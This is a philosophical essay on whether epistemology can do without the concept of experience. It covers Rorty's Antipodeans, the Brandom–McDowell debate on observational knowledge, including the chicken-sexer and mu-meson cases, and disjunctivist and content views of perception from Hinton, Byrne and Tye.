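If Rorty is right, the theory of knowledge does not need the word "experience", because philosophers can describe the causes of beliefs in physical terms and the reasons for them in terms of social practice. He also thinks the word is dangerous, because it tempts philosophers to look for a foundation beneath all human agreement. Talk of language seems less likely to do this, since anyone can observe how people talk.

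Rorty's own account of the history casts doubt on the charge that talk of experience is dangerous. Koopman (2007), in *Language is a Form of Experience*, recalls Rorty's view that philosophers first turned to language hoping to find a new foundation. Gottlob Frege, Bertrand Russell and the young Ludwig Wittgenstein hoped that the study of meaning would give philosophy a subject that no empirical science could take over. Later philosophers gave up this hope but went on studying language. Philosophers can presumably give up foundations and go on studying experience in the same way.

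Rorty accuses Dewey himself of looking for foundations. Dewey tried to show that human knowledge grows continuously out of the simpler ways organisms deal with their surroundings. Rorty objects that nobody needs facts about the nervous system to justify the claim that an action was the best available. *Dewey on Experience* accepts this point but replies that Rorty never shows Dewey using such facts to justify particular claims.

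Koopman finds better evidence for Rorty's charge in Dewey's remark that "primary experience", or experience before reflection, "furnishes the first data" for reflection. Dewey added that people can test the results of reflection only by returning to things as they crudely experience them. Koopman calls such passages quasi-foundationalist. They sound like Locke, but they may mean only that a theorist has to go back and see how things behave, which Galileo could do without treating any observation as beyond question.

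### The Antipodeans

Rorty's case so far concerns knowledge. Pains and other sensations seem harder to replace with talk, and *After Metaphysics* traces his attempts to deal with them back to the 1960s. In 1965 he compared sensations to unicorn horns. What people used to call unicorn horns are really narwhal tusks, and he suggested that people might someday say that what they used to call sensations are really brain processes. In 1970 he proposed that a state is mental if the community treats a person's sincere report of it as final. On this account, there would no longer be any mental states if people stopped treating such reports as final.

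In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Rorty imagines the Antipodeans, people very like us who live on the far side of the galaxy, build houses and write poems. Neurology and biochemistry were the first sciences in which they made great progress, so much of their everyday conversation is about their nerves. When a child heads for a hot stove, his mother shouts that he will stimulate his C-fibres, the nerve fibres that philosophers conventionally associate with pain. Someone looking at a visual illusion says that it sets off a certain bundle of neurons, but that she can see from the side that it isn't really a red rectangle. Antipodeans talk about what they believe and intend, but they have no word for sensations, and it has never occurred to them that they have minds.

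Philosophers on an expedition from Earth want to know whether Antipodeans feel pain. An Antipodean who burns his hand groans, pulls it away and says that his C-fibres are firing. Scientists then connect human and Antipodean brains so that the speech centre of each receives signals from the other's nerves. The Antipodean still reports C-fibres firing and the human still reports pain, so the experiment doesn't show whether Antipodeans have feelings or only nerves.

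Phenomenal realists, who hold that phenomenal experience exists, think there is an answer to whether Antipodeans feel pain, even if no experiment can reveal it. Perhaps burns hurt Antipodeans as they hurt us, and they only lack a word for the feeling. Or perhaps there is nothing it is like to be an Antipodean with a burnt hand, and they lack the feeling itself, which is far more important than lacking a word for it.

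Rorty answers that the Antipodeans lack only a way of talking. They can report their C-fibres without inference because their parents trained them to, just as ours trained us to say "It hurts." A realist will object that we also know what the pain is like, and that talk about fibres leaves this out. Robert Kraut (2020), reviewing Steven Levine's *Pragmatism, Objectivity, and Experience*, quotes Rorty's earlier reply to objections of this sort. Rorty wrote that "'adequate to' is an empty notion" when someone asks whether words are adequate to a wordless awareness. His reason is that people can compare a description with other descriptions but not with a bare feeling.

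The realist can press the point with a case in which an Antipodean is mistaken. He says that his C-fibres are firing, but an instrument shows that they are not, so he says that they only *seemed* to be firing. The realist takes this seeming to be the pain. Rorty could treat it as Sellars treated the necktie seller's "It looks green", as an inclination to make a claim that the speaker no longer endorses. This explains what the Antipodean says but not why he might still groan and clutch his hand. If he does, something is wrong with him that he has not yet managed to describe. Rorty would expect him to look for another state of his nerves to report, while the realist would say that he has already found the pain and lacks only a name for it.

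Rorty's account of the mental faces a separate difficulty. *After Metaphysics* illustrates it with a community whose members each keep a beetle in a box. If the community allowed no entomologist to correct a member's claims about her beetle, then on his account "I have a whirligig" (a kind of water beetle) would report a mental event. The essay uses the example to show that for Rorty a report's authority comes entirely from social practice. But the example also suggests that this practice is not enough to make something mental, since the beetle would still be an insect even if no one were allowed to correct its owner.

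*After Metaphysics* argues that Rorty's comparison with unicorn horns fails too. The comparison assumes that we would have no further use for talk of sensations if talk of brains explained and predicted behaviour equally well. But people also use the word "pain" to complain and to ask for help, and they usually treat the sufferer as the final authority on whether he or she is in pain. An Antipodean doctor could overrule a patient by pointing to a scan. Wittgenstein imagined people who could see each other's nerves at work. He thought they would have no concept of pain like ours, though they might have a related one, and said their life would "simply look quite different from ours".

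By 1979 Rorty had given up both the claim that there are no sensations and the claim that sensations are brain processes. He called them "merely awkward attempts" to express our natural reaction to the Antipodeans. So the story supports only the conclusion that people could explain behaviour and justify beliefs without a word for sensations, which is weaker than entity eliminativism about sensations. A realist can accept this conclusion, because Antipodeans who feel pain would still feel it without the word.

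### Pragmatists who keep experience

Joseph Margolis thinks that Rorty misread Dewey. In *Richard Rorty contra Rorty and John Dewey* (2014), he argues that Sellars's target has little to do with what Dewey called "given", which people pick out in the course of an inquiry. He also denies that Davidson or Rorty improved on Dewey's pragmatism. If Margolis is right, the argument against the Myth of the Given does not apply to Dewey, though it does not follow that anyone needs Dewey's concept of experience.

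Koopman takes the danger of foundations more seriously, and finds that several of Dewey's recent defenders use the language of the given. If primary experience does not affect whether a claim is justified, he argues, it is unclear why it matters to the theory of knowledge. If it does, they need to say how it differs from a foundation.

His own solution is to treat experience as something that unfolds in time, with language as one of its forms. Speaking and writing are then kinds of experience, as are cooking, hammering and hiking. Knowledge consists in moving successfully from earlier experiences to later ones, as when a hiker reaches a hut by acting on a belief about where the path leads. Since language is already part of experience, there is no gap between them for a theory to bridge.

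This removes the foundation, but it also makes "experience" cover nearly everything that people do, and the eliminativist never objected to the word in that sense. Koopman also says that there is no general test for whether a belief has led where it should and that people work it out in practice, which Rorty could accept.

Levine's *Pragmatism, Objectivity, and Experience* (2019) makes the stronger claim that nobody can account for objectivity without experience. By objectivity he means that people are answerable to the world as well as to one another. According to Céline Henne's review of the book, Levine thinks Rorty separated causes from reasons so sharply that the world could never give anyone a reason to think anything. In Levine's view, Rorty gave up sensation for this reason and gave up objectivity along with it.

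Levine uses two German words for what "experience" combines: *Erlebnis*, which is lived or phenomenal experience, and *Erfahrung*, which is learning by trying things and seeing what happens. He uses James's account of *Erlebnis* to explain how people come to think of objects as existing when nobody perceives them. People experience an object as the same object while their experiences of it change, and they experience what they see clearly as surrounded by more that they notice only vaguely. Levine uses Dewey's account of *Erfahrung* to explain how people learn from the world that they are wrong. When someone does not know what to make of a situation, she acts on an idea, and the resulting situation shows whether the idea was any good.

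Levine answers the charge that this brings back the Given by arguing that earlier problem-solving has shaped every experience, and that any experience may become doubtful and call for reasons. Henne thinks Levine could also have cited Dewey's denial that perceptual experience is knowledge in its own right. For Dewey, a person learns something from a perceptual experience only when she uses it as a sign of something else, as a hiker might use the smell of smoke as a sign of fire.

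Kraut asks what a rich concept of experience can do that rich rules of conversation cannot. One answer is that a whole community can follow its rules and still be wrong. Koopman cites Barry Allen's argument that agreeing that we know something differs from knowing it, since experts have sometimes agreed on things that turned out to be false. Rorty can say that the world later caused people to change their minds. But he also wants to say that some maps are better than others. On Tartaglia's reading, he can mean that a better map causes its users to respond more effectively to the landscape. Whether they reach a village, for example, does not depend on what anyone says.

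So getting things right takes more than conversation, as Levine claims, but his argument is more convincing for *Erfahrung* than for *Erlebnis*. Someone who follows a bad map gets lost and corrects it, and an eliminativist can describe this as action followed by feedback without mentioning how anything felt. Levine holds that the two kinds of experience depend on each other, but to refute eliminativism he would have to show that people could not learn from their failures without phenomenal experience.

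### Infants, animals and skills

Newborn babies and animals do not take part in conversations, but they respond to the world and learn from it. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, Rorty distinguishes awareness as the ability to respond to stimuli from awareness that involves giving reasons, and holds that babies have only the first. He grants that a baby can know what pain is like, but says she cannot know what sort of thing pain is until she joins the practice of talking about it.

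Rorty also tries to explain why adults attribute feelings to babies but not to photoelectric cells. He thinks that people extend a kind of honorary membership in their community to whatever reminds them of themselves. On his account, people sympathise more with koalas than with pigs, although pigs do better on intelligence tests, because pigs do not writhe in a sufficiently human way. This may be right about human sympathy, but it does not show whether the pig is in pain. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989) Rorty himself called pain "nonlinguistic". Tartaglia suspects that Rorty's earlier explanation of why people attribute pain makes this concession smaller than it looks. But if pain exists before language, talk about language cannot replace talk about pain, and Rorty's proposal applies only to the theory of justification.

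Even there, skills are a problem for Rorty's proposal. A child learns to ride a bicycle mostly by trying and falling off, and many adults who ride well cannot say how they stay upright. Koopman reports Allen's view that skills and the things people make with them are central to knowledge, and that a well-made bridge is a better example of knowledge than a true belief about a cat on a mat. Rorty replies that a bridge can be an example of knowledge only because people have practices for justifying the claim that it is well made. The claim does need justifying, but whether the bridge holds under a lorry does not depend on what people have agreed to say, and part of the engineers' skill is making sure that it holds.

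"Language" is therefore too narrow to replace "experience" in Dewey's sense. It omits the cyclist's balance and a dog's learning which gate is usually open. Dewey's own substitute, "culture", would include the cyclist and the bridge but probably not the dog. An eliminativist can fill the gap with habits, trained responses and learning from feedback, without saying that anyone has a perceptual experience. She then has to explain how a trained response, which a dog or a thermometer might also have, can become a judgement that someone can defend.

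## Brandom's account of observation without experience

According to Brandom, a trained response becomes a judgement when the person who makes it can use it in reasoning. Things around a person act on her senses and produce a response that physiology can describe. If she has the right training, she responds with a perceptual judgement, such as the judgement that there is a tomato on the stall. In *No Experience Necessary*, Brandom argues that we can explain how she knows about the tomato without positing another state between the physical response and the judgement.

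The state Brandom has in mind would have conceptual content, such as that there is a tomato on the stall, so it could serve as evidence, but the person in it would not yet have judged anything. McDowell thinks that perceptual experiences are states of this kind. Brandom accepts that this view is coherent and avoids the Myth of the Given, but he objects that the extra state is not needed to explain anything.

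Brandom would remove only this extra state, as R4 and R5 propose. In his 750-page book *Making It Explicit* (1994), he mentions the word "experience" but never uses it.

### From a response to a report

Brandom explains observation in terms of two abilities. The simpler one is a reliable differential responsive disposition, a stable tendency to respond to one kind of stimulus differently from others. Iron has one, since it rusts in some surroundings and not others, and so do thermostats and land mines. What a creature can respond to depends on its body and training. For example, people cannot tell radio frequencies apart without equipment, and blind mammals cannot tell colours apart.

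Suppose someone trains a parrot to say "That's red" in exactly the circumstances in which a human observer would. Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, holds that the parrot has not claimed that anything is red, because it does not treat "red" as following from "scarlet", as implying "coloured" or as ruling out "green". The parrot cannot draw conclusions from the noise it makes, though its owner can, just as she can from a thermometer reading.

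The parrot does not grasp the word's inferential role, which consists of what follows from a claim, what supports it and what it rules out. A person grasps this role if she can tell good inferences from bad ones in practice, even if she cannot state any rules. When she says that something is red, she also commits herself, so other people can ask for her evidence and hold her to the consequences. Adults do not usually take a two-year-old who says "The house is on fire" to be making a claim, but they would ask a five-year-old how she knows and what they should do about it.

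Brandom explains how a child gets from one stage to the other. She first learns to say "green" in front of green things, as a parrot could. Then she learns that she may go on from "green" to "coloured" but not to "red". This training also gives her responsive dispositions, but now she is responding to other people's words and her own. Eventually adults begin to treat her as responsible for what she says. Brandom thinks the community decides how much skill is enough for this, much as it decides when a signature on a mortgage is binding. Some seventeen-year-olds understand a loan better than some twenty-two-year-olds do, but a community makes no factual mistake if it holds only the older ones to what they sign.

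This explains how a trained response can become a judgement, but it makes the boundary between the two less sharp than the parrot example suggests. If a child's skill at inference also consists of trained responses, then a parrot with enough of them would differ from her only in how people treated it. Brandom could accept this, since such a parrot could defend what it said, which no actual parrot or thermostat comes close to doing.

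A perceptual judgement is non-inferential only in how it arises. The tomato prompts the shopper to say "That's red" without any reasoning on her part. But her words count as a claim only because they can serve as a premise or a conclusion. Brandom infers that no language could consist entirely of observation reports, even reports about the speaker's own mind.

In *No Experience Necessary*, Brandom counts a report as observational knowledge if it is true, the speaker is reliable about such things, and she knows that she is. The shopper can meet these conditions, but the parrot and the thermostat cannot, however accurate they are, because they never claim anything. In other works, Brandom drops the requirement that the speaker know she is reliable. As McDowell explains, it is then enough if someone else can vouch for her.

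Both philosophers distinguish animals from machines. Brandom separates sentience, which parrots have, from sapience, the ability to apply concepts. McDowell allows that animals without language have desires, awareness and even a kind of knowledge. An animal that runs from danger is responding to a real reason to run, but it cannot step back and ask whether the reason is a good one. McDowell thinks only language makes that kind of reflection possible.

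### Mu mesons and newly hatched chicks

Brandom applies his account to a physicist who studies mu mesons, subatomic particles now usually called muons. She uses a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails. At first she notices a hooked trail and infers that a mu meson made it. With practice she stops making this inference and reports a mu meson as soon as the trail appears. Brandom holds that if she is reliable and knows it, she is now observing mu mesons.

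The observer's response depends on a chain of events that includes the particle, the vapour trail and the image on her retina. According to Brandom, the concept she applies determines which of them she is reporting, so she is reporting the particle and not, as one might object, the trail or the image. If something is a mu meson, it follows that it is much smaller than a finger, which does not follow if it is a hooked vapour trail.

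If a colleague doubts her report, the physicist may point to the shape of the trail and argue that a mu meson must have caused it. This does not show that she was inferring all along, because people can defend a belief with an argument that played no part in how they formed it. The report of the trail is safer than the report of the particle because fewer things can go wrong between the trail and the physicist, and because many more people can learn to recognise a hooked trail.

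On this account, observable things are not a special kind of thing. In Brandom's example, astronomers first posited Pluto to explain irregularities in Neptune's orbit and later saw it through better telescopes, but Pluto itself did not change. He thinks everything real is observable in principle, and that with the right training a person could even observe what someone means or whether an act is right.

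The physicist's case is good evidence that people can observe more than colours and shapes, but weaker evidence that observation requires no experience, because she still sees the trail, which presumably looks hooked to her. Brandom gives a reason to think she can observe a mu meson without having a separate experience of it, but someone who believes in perceptual experience can reply that her experience of the trail lets her observe the particle.

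Brandom's other test case, the chicken sexers, is harder to answer in this way. Trainers correct these workers until they can reliably sort newly hatched chicks by sex. The workers don't know which features they are responding to, but they come to know that they are reliable. Brandom says that a worker who correctly classifies a chick as male without inferring it has observational knowledge that the chick is male.

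The workers think that they can tell by looking. Brandom supposes that they are mistaken and that they rely on smell. He had heard that this is true of real chicken sexers, but he cites no study, and McDowell calls them "the chicken-sexers of epistemological folklore". The argument requires only that such people be possible.

If chicken sexers can be wrong about which sense they are using, someone else needs a way to find out. Brandom suggests changing the conditions to see what makes their performance better or worse, which doesn't require asking them how the chicks seem to them. For example, if they sort the chicks equally well in dim light but do badly with their noses blocked, they are using smell.

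The test identifies the sense organ that carries the information, but it cannot show whether a chick *appears* male to the person holding it. If dim light had spoiled the sorting instead, and blocked noses had made no difference, investigators would know that the workers were using their eyes. They still would not know whether each chick looked male or female to the workers, or whether the workers simply found themselves with a belief about its sex. McDowell thinks this difference separates perception from something that merely resembles it.

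### What "it looks green" leaves out

Anyone who wants to do without perceptual experience has to explain why people talk about how things look. Brandom adapts Sellars's account of John, the necktie seller who says "It looks green" under electric light to avoid endorsing the claim that a tie is green. Brandom adds that what John said comes from the same trained disposition that would otherwise have led him to say "It is green". The remark replaces a longer one, that he is inclined to call the tie green and would if he did not know about the lighting.

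People make mistakes about what colour a thing is, but it seems that they cannot be mistaken about what colour it looks to them. Descartes concluded that each person has infallible knowledge of a realm of appearances. On Brandom's account, John cannot be wrong because he has not claimed anything. This also explains why "It seems to seem green" is no more cautious than "It seems green". By saying "seems" once, John has already withheld the only claim he might have made, so saying it again makes no difference.

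A speaker can also withhold part of a claim. "The apple over there looks red" leaves the colour open but commits the speaker to there being an apple, whereas "It looks as though there were a red apple over there" leaves both open. If there is no apple, only the first speaker has to take something back. Brandom doubts that anyone could explain this difference by treating both remarks as reports of a special inner object.

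Brandom is less successful with indefinite looks. A figure may look many-sided without looking to have any particular number of sides, such as 119. Brandom says that a speaker who reports this endorses only the more general claim that the figure has many sides. But McDowell, in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, points out that someone who says that a figure *looks* many-sided does not endorse even that. In Sellars's account, the experience itself contains an indefinite claim, and the speaker withholds her endorsement of it.

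This mistake is part of a larger disagreement about what Sellars meant. Brandom says that statements about how things look do not report anything, not even the speaker's dispositions, but Sellars says that they are reports. When John says that the tie looks green to him, he reports that his experience is, as an experience, just like one of seeing that a tie is green. As McDowell puts it, John is still committed to his experience containing the claim that the tie is green. Coates and de Vries (2010), in *Brandom's Two-Ply Error*, also hold that such sentences are reports and make claims, and argue that Brandom's reading would make Sellars's analysis incoherent.

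The text favours McDowell, so Brandom cannot easily claim Sellars's authority for doing without experience. He might still be right about what people do when they say how things look. To test this, suppose a chicken sexer hears that she has been making mistakes all week. She picks up a chick and says, "I'm inclined to call this one male, but I don't trust myself today." Like John, she expresses a trained disposition and withholds her endorsement. The tie looks green to John, but the chick does not look male to her.

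Brandom could reply that people use "looks" only for dispositions that depend on the eyes. That would exclude workers who rely on smell, but not those who rely on their eyes without knowing what they are responding to, and the chicks do not look male to these workers either. His account explains well what John does with the claim that the tie is green, but not how a look differs from a hunch.

The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them seem unequal, raises a related problem. Brandom thinks, though he is not sure, that he has become so familiar with the illusion that neither line looks longer to him now. If so, he has lost both the disposition to call them unequal and the look, as one would expect on his account. But many people who know the illusion well have no temptation to call the lines unequal and still find that one looks longer. Brandom would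 have to say that they keep a disposition that their knowledge always blocks. They may well have one, but it is hard to believe that when they say that one line looks longer, they are only telling us what they would have said if they had known less.

### McDowell's two kinds of non-inferential belief

McDowell holds that people use the same conceptual abilities in perceiving as in judging, but that in perceiving they use them passively. The shopper decides what to conclude about the price of tomatoes, but not whether to see a red one. Unless she has a reason for suspicion, she then endorses what her experience presents. Since McDowell also thinks concepts come with language, he concludes that cats and chimpanzees do not have perceptual experiences in this sense, though they are sensitive to their surroundings in other ways.

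McDowell adds that when perception goes well, the content of the experience is the fact itself. If the shopper sees a red tomato, the fact that it is there is visible to her. If she is hallucinating, she is in a different state that she cannot tell apart from seeing. McDowell denies that the two cases share a single experience that becomes perception when it happens to be accurate. He thinks anyone who starts with such a shared experience cannot explain how experiences even seem to be about the world.

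The chicken sexers are different because they never see the sex of the chick. They respond blindly, although they have learned to trust their responses. In *No Experience Necessary*, Brandom reports that McDowell would probably grant them observational knowledge in a broad sense but deny that they perceive that a chick is male. McDowell also thinks their justification depends on an inference. A worker is entitled to believe this chick is male because she is inclined to say so and her inclinations are usually right. A bystander who knew her record could draw the same conclusion, so she has no better grounds than he does.

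Brandom classifies the workers' knowledge as non-inferential because they did not reach it by reasoning. *McDowell and Brandom on Observational Knowledge* (Čukljević, 2021) describes McDowell's later objection that this is a point about psychology. McDowell holds that knowledge is inferential if the person would have to cite an inference to justify the belief, however they came to hold it. Brandom replied that how someone acquired a belief can also matter to its justification. A person who says "I remember it" or "I see it" indicates where her belief came from without offering a premise. He also suggested that he and McDowell differ mainly over words, since they agree about who can give which reasons.

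Čukljević thinks that Brandom conceded too much here. But McDowell objects that Brandom overlooks one kind of support because he assumes that one claim can support another only through inference. Someone who can tell colours by looking may defend her claim that a tie is green by saying, "I can tell a green thing when I see one." McDowell insists that this does not make her knowledge inferential. She is showing that she has the authority to speak about colours, not giving a premise from which it follows that the tie is green. "This is a good light for telling what colour something is" works in the same way.

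McDowell makes a good case against the assumption, and against the view that a person can have observational knowledge without knowing that she is reliable. But a chicken sexer who knows her record can say, "I can tell a male chick when I handle one." If this sort of remark does not make knowledge of colours inferential, it should not make her knowledge inferential either. To distinguish the two cases, McDowell has to appeal to something other than reliability, and the obvious candidate is that the tie's colour is present to the person in her experience. McDowell leaves the question of what experience contributes to Sellars's account for another occasion.

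Čukljević uses an example from Alvin Goldman to argue that reliability matters more than experience. A man looks at a barn in good viewing conditions and believes it is a barn. Unknown to him, it is the only real barn in an area with 999 convincing façades. Nothing is wrong with his experience, yet many people hesitate to say he knows it is a barn. Brandom can explain their hesitation by saying that the man is unreliable about barns in that area. Čukljević does not see how McDowell could explain it, and asks what experience adds to the justification if reliability makes the difference.

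If the hesitation is right, the example shows that an accurate experience is not always enough for knowledge. It does not show that someone could have perceptual knowledge without one, since a person may need both experience and reliability. Brandom's explanation also has the awkward consequence that the man's reliability depends on the region considered. If most barns in the rest of the state are real, he is unreliable in the area but reliable in the state. Brandom accepts that no fact of nature determines which region is right, and that the choice depends on the assumptions of whoever is deciding whether the man knows.

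### Does the world only cause what people think?

McDowell's deepest objection concerns what it takes to have thoughts about the world at all. In *Mind and World* (1994) he criticises Davidson for settling for "a merely causal, not rational linkage between thinking and independent reality", as Brandom quotes him. If John's tie only causes him to say "blue", his remark is like rust on iron. Other remarks may follow from it, but McDowell does not see why any of them would be about a tie. He thinks the tie's colour must be able to give John a reason for what he thinks, and that it can do this only if it appears to John in experience.

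McDowell holds that inference cannot supply this connection. When someone judges that a thing is blue because it is visibly blue, her reason is the same fact that she judges to be so. *A Paradox of Inferentialism* (Turbanti 2019) discusses McDowell's remark that the only matching inference would be "P; so P", which repeats the claim without supporting it. McDowell concludes that looking at a thing gives a person a reason in a way that arguing for a claim does not.

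Brandom agrees with McDowell that people are rationally responsible for their perceptual judgements. McDowell explains this responsibility by saying that experience presents a content and the person then decides whether to endorse it. *No Experience Necessary* describes this as the view that facts wrest from us "only petitions for judgments". Brandom thinks this intermediate stage is unnecessary. A person may find herself with a perceptual judgement she did not choose, and in his view her responsibility for it consists only in being able to criticise it afterwards in light of her other beliefs. He suspects McDowell of falling back on an old picture in which the mind entertains possible judgements until an act of will selects some of them.

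John's case shows how such criticism might work. The tie causes him to judge that it is green indoors and blue outdoors. He did not choose either judgement, but they conflict, and what he knows about electric light gives him a reason to keep the one he made outdoors. The world has led him to correct his judgement through causes and inferences, without his ever considering the tie's colour before judging it.

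McDowell can reply that if both judgements were blind responses, their conflict would show only that at least one of them was wrong. John would have no reason to trust his judgement outdoors except the past success of similar judgements, which he would have checked by making more blind responses. Brandom does not think that anyone has to justify all her responses at once. Čukljević explains that, for Brandom, a reliably formed judgement stands by default until someone raises a good reason to doubt it. This stops the regress of reasons, but it will not satisfy someone who wants to know how John's words came to be about colours.

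Brandom answers that question by combining the two abilities he started with. "Blue" is about a colour because people reliably respond to blue things with it and use it correctly in their reasoning. Without the link to blue things, it would be like a term in pure mathematics. To refute this account, McDowell must show that a speaker who met both conditions might still have no thoughts about colours.

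Čukljević thinks McDowell should focus on this question about content rather than the one about justification. He imagines an advanced artificial intelligence that responds reliably to its surroundings, gives and asks for reasons, and looks like a human being. He expects Brandom to say that whether to count it as one of us is a practical decision about how to treat it. He expects McDowell to insist that without direct sensory experience it would not have observational beliefs of the human kind. But if the machine could give every reason a person can for thinking a tie is blue, it is hard to say what the person's belief would be about that the machine's would not. The example appeals to the conviction that experience is necessary but adds no argument for it.

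### How could anyone tell that an experience is present?

In *No Experience Necessary*, Brandom admits that the distinction between perceiving a thing and merely responding to it is intuitively appealing. But he worries that its appeal may be *only* intuitive, since philosophers still have many intuitions inherited from Descartes, and he asks what the distinction explains. He expects McDowell to insist that perceptual experiences exist and belong in the theory whether or not it needs them. Brandom answers that anyone who says this must accept that further questions about these experiences have answers, including when a person is having one.

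The physicist's case shows how awkward such questions can be. She began by inferring that there were mu mesons in the chamber and later learned to report them directly. She may also have begun to have experiences in which mu mesons were present to her, or she may only have become quick at responding to trails. Two physicists might make the same reports, defend them in the same way and make the same mistakes, even if only one of them had experiences of mu mesons. Brandom's test with the lights and the blocked noses could not distinguish them.

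One could ask each physicist whether mu mesons look any particular way to her. But according to Brandom, her answer would express a disposition to make a claim, and these physicists have the same dispositions. McDowell could insist that the answer reports an experience, as Sellars thought, but he would then be relying on the disputed experience to explain how she knows the answer.

The reasons people can give seem to provide a better test. A physicist whose report of a particle is challenged can cite the shape of the trail, whereas the chicken sexer can cite only her record. Judging colours is more like sexing chicks in this respect, which is a problem for McDowell. If someone challenges the shopper's claim that a tomato is red, she may have no more basic feature to mention. She can say that it looks red, that the light is good or that she is a good judge of colours. A chicken sexer could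 make remarks like the last two, so only the look sets the shopper's case apart, and Brandom wants to know what it adds.

One could take a position between the two philosophers, agreeing with McDowell that experience makes people answerable to the world and using Brandom's method to explain what they must be able to do to have experiences. Brandom's two abilities would probably not be enough. The explanation could also draw on what he calls practical intentionality, which people show when they deal skilfully with things around them and adjust what they do in response to the results.

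This would give Brandom a test that does not depend on what people say about how things seem. Someone who sees that a tie is green can usually get a better look at its colour by carrying it to the window, tilting it out of the glare or holding it next to another tie. The chicken sexer cannot explore the sex of a chick in this way, because she does not know whether she is responding to its look or its smell, and so does not know whether to turn up the lamp or sniff. If she learned what she was responding to and how to get more of it, it would be natural to say that she had begun to perceive that a chick is male.

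McDowell might object that she could acquire all these skills while the chick's sex remained invisible to her. He would then need to say what else she lacks. Brandom could accept the test, since it concerns only what people can do, but accepting it would weaken his case for elimination, because he would have explained what perceptual experience consists in. That is a reason to revise the concept and not to replace it, as R5 requires.

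## Whether seeing something involves an item called an experience

Brandom and McDowell disagree about what perceptual experiences contribute to knowledge. One can also doubt that such experiences exist. When a shopper sees a tomato, there is the shopper and the tomato, and she sees it. Many philosophers add a further item, her visual experience of the tomato, and think that it could have been just the same if no tomato had been there.

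In *The Puzzle of Transparency*, Tye describes the usual assumption that when someone looks at a red apple in good light, the apple in front of her causes another particular thing, an experience, in her mind. Paul Snowdon gives a stricter definition, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunctivism*, according to which an experience is an event whose intrinsic nature does not depend on anything outside the person who has it.

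Someone can deny that seeing involves an item called an experience and still accept that things look a certain way to people. Byrne (2023), in *Papineau on Sensory Experience*, considers what is true of him when he looks at a yellow ball on a lawn. He sees the ball, the ball looks yellow to him, and he seems to see a yellow ball. The first two could not be true without the ball, but the third could, since someone who hallucinates a yellow ball also seems to see one. Byrne accepts all three, and the dispute is over whether they are true because he has something else, an experience, with its own nature.

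### Hinton's disjunctions

A person who is unsure whether a light flashed may say, "I seem to see a flash of light." Her remark could be true whether or not there was a flash, so it is natural to think she is describing something that happens in both cases.

J. M. Hinton proposed another reading in a 1967 paper and in his book *Experiences* (1973). He called the remark "a more compact way of saying" that either she sees a flash of light or she has an illusion of one, where "illusion" includes hallucination. An "either/or" statement is true if either half is true. The philosopher Don Locke gave the example "This is a woman, or a man dressed as a woman." Someone who says this is not claiming that there is a third, neutral sort of being.

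The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) explains that Hinton wanted to shift the burden of proof, not to prove that seeing and hallucinating have nothing in common. Someone who says "either I see a flash or I'm having that illusion" does not say which is happening, and so does not say what sort of event it is. If "I seem to see a flash" is equivalent to this, then it does not report an event common to seeing and hallucinating, and anyone who believes in such an event needs another reason.

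Snowdon objected that an "either/or" statement can be equivalent to one that reports something common to both alternatives. "She wrote down either 2 or an odd prime number" is equivalent to "She wrote down a prime number", which says what sort of number it was. So even if Hinton is right about the equivalence, "I seem to see a flash" might still report one sort of event. Snowdon still credits Hinton with casting doubt on the idea that our ordinary use of such remarks commits us to a common event, though that use does not commit us to denying one either.

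Hinton's account also leaves unexplained what makes an illusion an illusion of a *flash*. Saying that the person has an experience of the kind people have when they see flashes reintroduces the item common to seeing and illusion. M. G. F. Martin, who developed Hinton's approach, answers that the person cannot tell by reflection that she is not seeing a flash. Susanna Siegel objects that a dog cannot reflect on its experiences, so this would not explain what a dog seems to see. She also points out that someone can have an experience as of a scene like those in M. C. Escher's drawings, although nobody could really see such a scene because it is impossible. These are good objections to explaining "seeming to see" as an inability to tell the difference, but they do not show that whoever seems to see something must have a further item in her mind.

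Most philosophers who follow Hinton keep the noun "experience". Many of them are naïve realists, who hold that when the shopper sees a tomato, the tomato itself is part of her experience. On this view, she could not have had that experience without the tomato, and someone who hallucinates a tomato has a different kind of experience. These philosophers accept that there are experiences but deny that the two cases have one in common.

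### Byrne's restatement

In *Experience and Content*, Byrne argues for dropping the noun "experience" from the content view, the thesis that perceptual experiences represent the world as being a certain way. Byrne (2007) had already stated the view without the noun in *Topics in the Philosophy of Mind*, a set of lecture slides.

| With the noun | Without the noun |
|---|---|
| Perceptual experiences have representational content. | There is an attitude, "experiencing", that a person can have towards a proposition. It is a state, and not just a tendency to believe. A person can experience that something is so when it is not. She has this attitude in ordinary perception, and "the way things look" roughly conveys what she experiences to be so. |

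The change is like rewriting "She has a belief whose content is that it is raining" as "She believes that it is raining." Like a belief, the attitude is mistaken if the world is not as the attitude represents it.

Byrne thinks this attitude best explains illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, someone who knows that the two lines are equal does not believe that they are unequal, but she still experiences that they are. By contrast, a passer-by who knows that the food in a restaurant window is plastic neither believes nor experiences that it is tasty, so she is not under an illusion.

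A naïve realist might reply that seeing simply presents objects to people and involves no such attitude. Byrne answers with the example of a galah, a pink Australian cockatoo. Someone looking at the bird is presented with it as pink but not as having been born in Canberra, so the theory has to mention both the bird and the fact that it is pink. Byrne thinks the naïve realist therefore needs an attitude too, "perceiving" that something is so, which people can have only towards truths. He prefers "experiencing" because it also covers illusions.

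Byrne doubts that there are "visual experiences" specifically as John Searle and many others conceive of them (Byrne 2012, *Knowing What I See*, citing his 2009 paper). Searle holds that someone who sees a yellow station wagon has an experience whose content is a whole proposition. In Searle's considered view, this proposition is partly about the experience itself: there is a yellow station wagon there, and it is causing this very experience.

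Tye (2007), in *Intentionalism and the Argument from No Common Content*, finds it hard to believe that experiences refer to themselves. When he sees a tomato, his experience seems to be only about the tomato. He compares the experience to a police radar gun that registers a Ferrari's speed as 90 miles per hour. The reading is of the Ferrari's speed because of how the gun is connected to the car, but the reading does not include that connection. Tye concludes only that experiences do not represent themselves, and he still believes that experiences exist.

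Byrne's more general reason for suspicion is that people do not seem to come across their experiences. Someone who grasps a nettle can attend to the nettle or to the stinging pain in her hand. Someone who sees a hawk on a fence post can attend to the hawk, but there is no second thing, corresponding to the pain, for her to attend to instead. If a friend asks whether she sees the hawk, she looks at the fence post to answer.

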